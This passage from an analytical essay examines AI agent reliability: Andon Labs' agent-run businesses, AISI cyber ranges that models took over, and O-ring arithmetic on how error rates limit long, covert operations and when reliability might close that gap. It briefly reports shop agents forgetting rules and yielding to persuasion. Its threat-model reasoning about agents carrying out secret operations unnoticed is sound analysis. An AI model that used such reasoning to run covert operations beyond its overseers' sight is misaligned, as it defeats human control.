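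In the latest experiment, on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models start five online businesses each, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents could start subagents but had no human help. They could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to deliver every order within 24 hours. The table adds up the results for each business on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

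| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent least, which is weak evidence of business sense. 77 hours is also too short to judge any new business. The experiment had no human entrepreneurs for comparison, and many human entrepreneurs would have lost money in their first three days too. The 15 businesses together lost $2,742, so a single modest success would have covered all the losses. Starting many businesses and keeping the best is a use for cheap work, though these agents haven't yet produced a success.

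The shops that ran for months are better evidence about reliability. Their agents forgot their own rules, gave in to persuasion and ordered things nobody could use. Staff could fix these mistakes, and Andon Labs or Anthropic covered the losses. An agent that made the same mistakes in a treaty negotiation or a secret operation would have no one to correct them.

### Simulated cyber operations

Agents have become far more reliable at long technical work. AISI measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to take over in many dependent stages. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI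 cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten.

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, those results would imply a success rate per step of 96.3% for the first version and 98.4% for the second. Cutting errors per step by a little more than half doubled the completion rate, as the O-ring model predicts.

On 1 December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route planted for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

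| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs is a striking result, but a model with a true success rate of only 78% would do as well about one time in twenty. The conditions also helped the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than the designers intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most real organisations also rely on.

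For a secret operation, the most important gap is that the network had automatic protection software but no security team or incident response, so an agent usually lost only time when an attempt failed. This puts the agents near the right-hand column of the table of retries. The results are strong evidence that agents can persist through a long technical job, but weak evidence that they could do it unnoticed.

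### How soon might reliability catch up?

The best reply to the O-ring argument is that reliability is rising quickly, so a route that is closed to an agent with 80% reliability may open to one with 99%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, came out only months before the two models that always solved it.

Time horizons give a rough estimate of the delay between 50% and 80% reliability. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches the current 50% horizon after about two and a half doublings, or nine months. This assumes the two horizons grow at similar rates, as METR finds they do. AISI's November 2025 estimates for cyber tasks also gave the same doubling time, eight months, at both levels.

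Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. METR says that this would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, but estimates of the gap between them depend on the curve used. The 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter under the half-life model and about 300 times shorter under the curve fitted to GPT-5. At the current pace, it would take 22 or 30 months to reach today's 50% horizon. The best models complete a week-long task about half the time in late 2026, so they would complete it 99% of the time between autumn 2028 and mid-2029.

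Reliability of 99% per week would still be too low for the longest routes. A two-year operation contains about 100 working weeks, so an agent with that reliability would have a 37% chance of finishing without a failure. For a 99% chance, it would need to be 99.99% reliable each week. Models also fail some tasks every time, so a rise in average reliability may leave a particular step as hard as before.

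A group doesn't have to wait for fully reliable agents if it can put people on the steps that matter most. In a second version of Kremer's model, workers do the tasks in order and can throw out a spoiled item before anyone wastes more work on it. The best workers then take the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most value. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure. Rembrandt painted the face and hands, and only if the rest was good enough.

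Suppose a job has 20 steps. Agents can check and repeat 17 of them until they are right, but nobody can retry the other three. If agents that are right 95% of the time also do those three, the job succeeds 86% of the time. If people who are right 99% of the time do them, it succeeds 97% of the time. Three skilled people with many cheap agents could then do nearly as well as 20 skilled people who can also check and repeat their work, and much better than 20 who get one try each.

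This arrangement is the most likely to open the closed routes early, and Andon Labs has already used it to handle Luna's dismissal of a worker. It requires knowing in advance which steps are irreversible. In a negotiation or a secret operation, that is often clear only afterwards, because a careless email can turn out to matter more than the signing ceremony. The arrangement also doesn't speed up the parts that wait on courts, patients or elections.

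### When speed decides

Sometimes a careful answer comes too late to be useful. Once a software flaw becomes public, the software's owner has to fix it before attackers exploit it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that AI could cut the time attackers need to do so from days to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*. Lbath and colleagues' records show no such change yet.

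Suppose one firm's agents install a fix within an hour, and it works 90% of the time. Another firm's staff take three days, and their fix works 99% of the time. Attackers will eventually reach any firm that stays unprotected, after a random delay. The table shows the chance of a break-in at each firm, and at a third firm that uses the agents' fix at once and has its staff check it three days later.

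| Attackers' average delay | Fast agents | Careful staff | Agents, then staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 12% | 78% | 10% |
| 30 days | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 60 days | 10% | 6% | under 1% |

The fast, fallible firm does better than the careful one if attackers take less than about a month, and worse if they take longer. The third firm does best in every row, because an early fix that fails leaves the staff no worse off. Cheap agents can also find flaws before attackers do. In one AISI trial, a frontier model found a five-step weakness in a shared computing system for under £150 in tokens. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

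A hasty fix can also do harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Releasing a fix to a few machines first is slower but limits the damage if the fix is faulty.

Financial markets reward speed more directly, because the first trader to act on a piece of news takes most of the profit. A fast program that is right on 55% of its trades can earn more than an analyst who is always right but acts too late, provided each trade is small. Without a limit on losses, one fault can cost more than years of small gains. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, and investors had to rescue the firm within days.

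In war, avoiding mistakes can matter more than speed. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so navies let automatic guns fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot. But decisions made this fast can kill allies, as in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, and both crew members died.

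A decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons is also urgent, but a mistake there is far worse than a delay. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction, but he couldn't be sure he was right until several minutes had passed without an explosion. A faster system that relied on the satellites would have passed on an alarm that commanders had only minutes to question.
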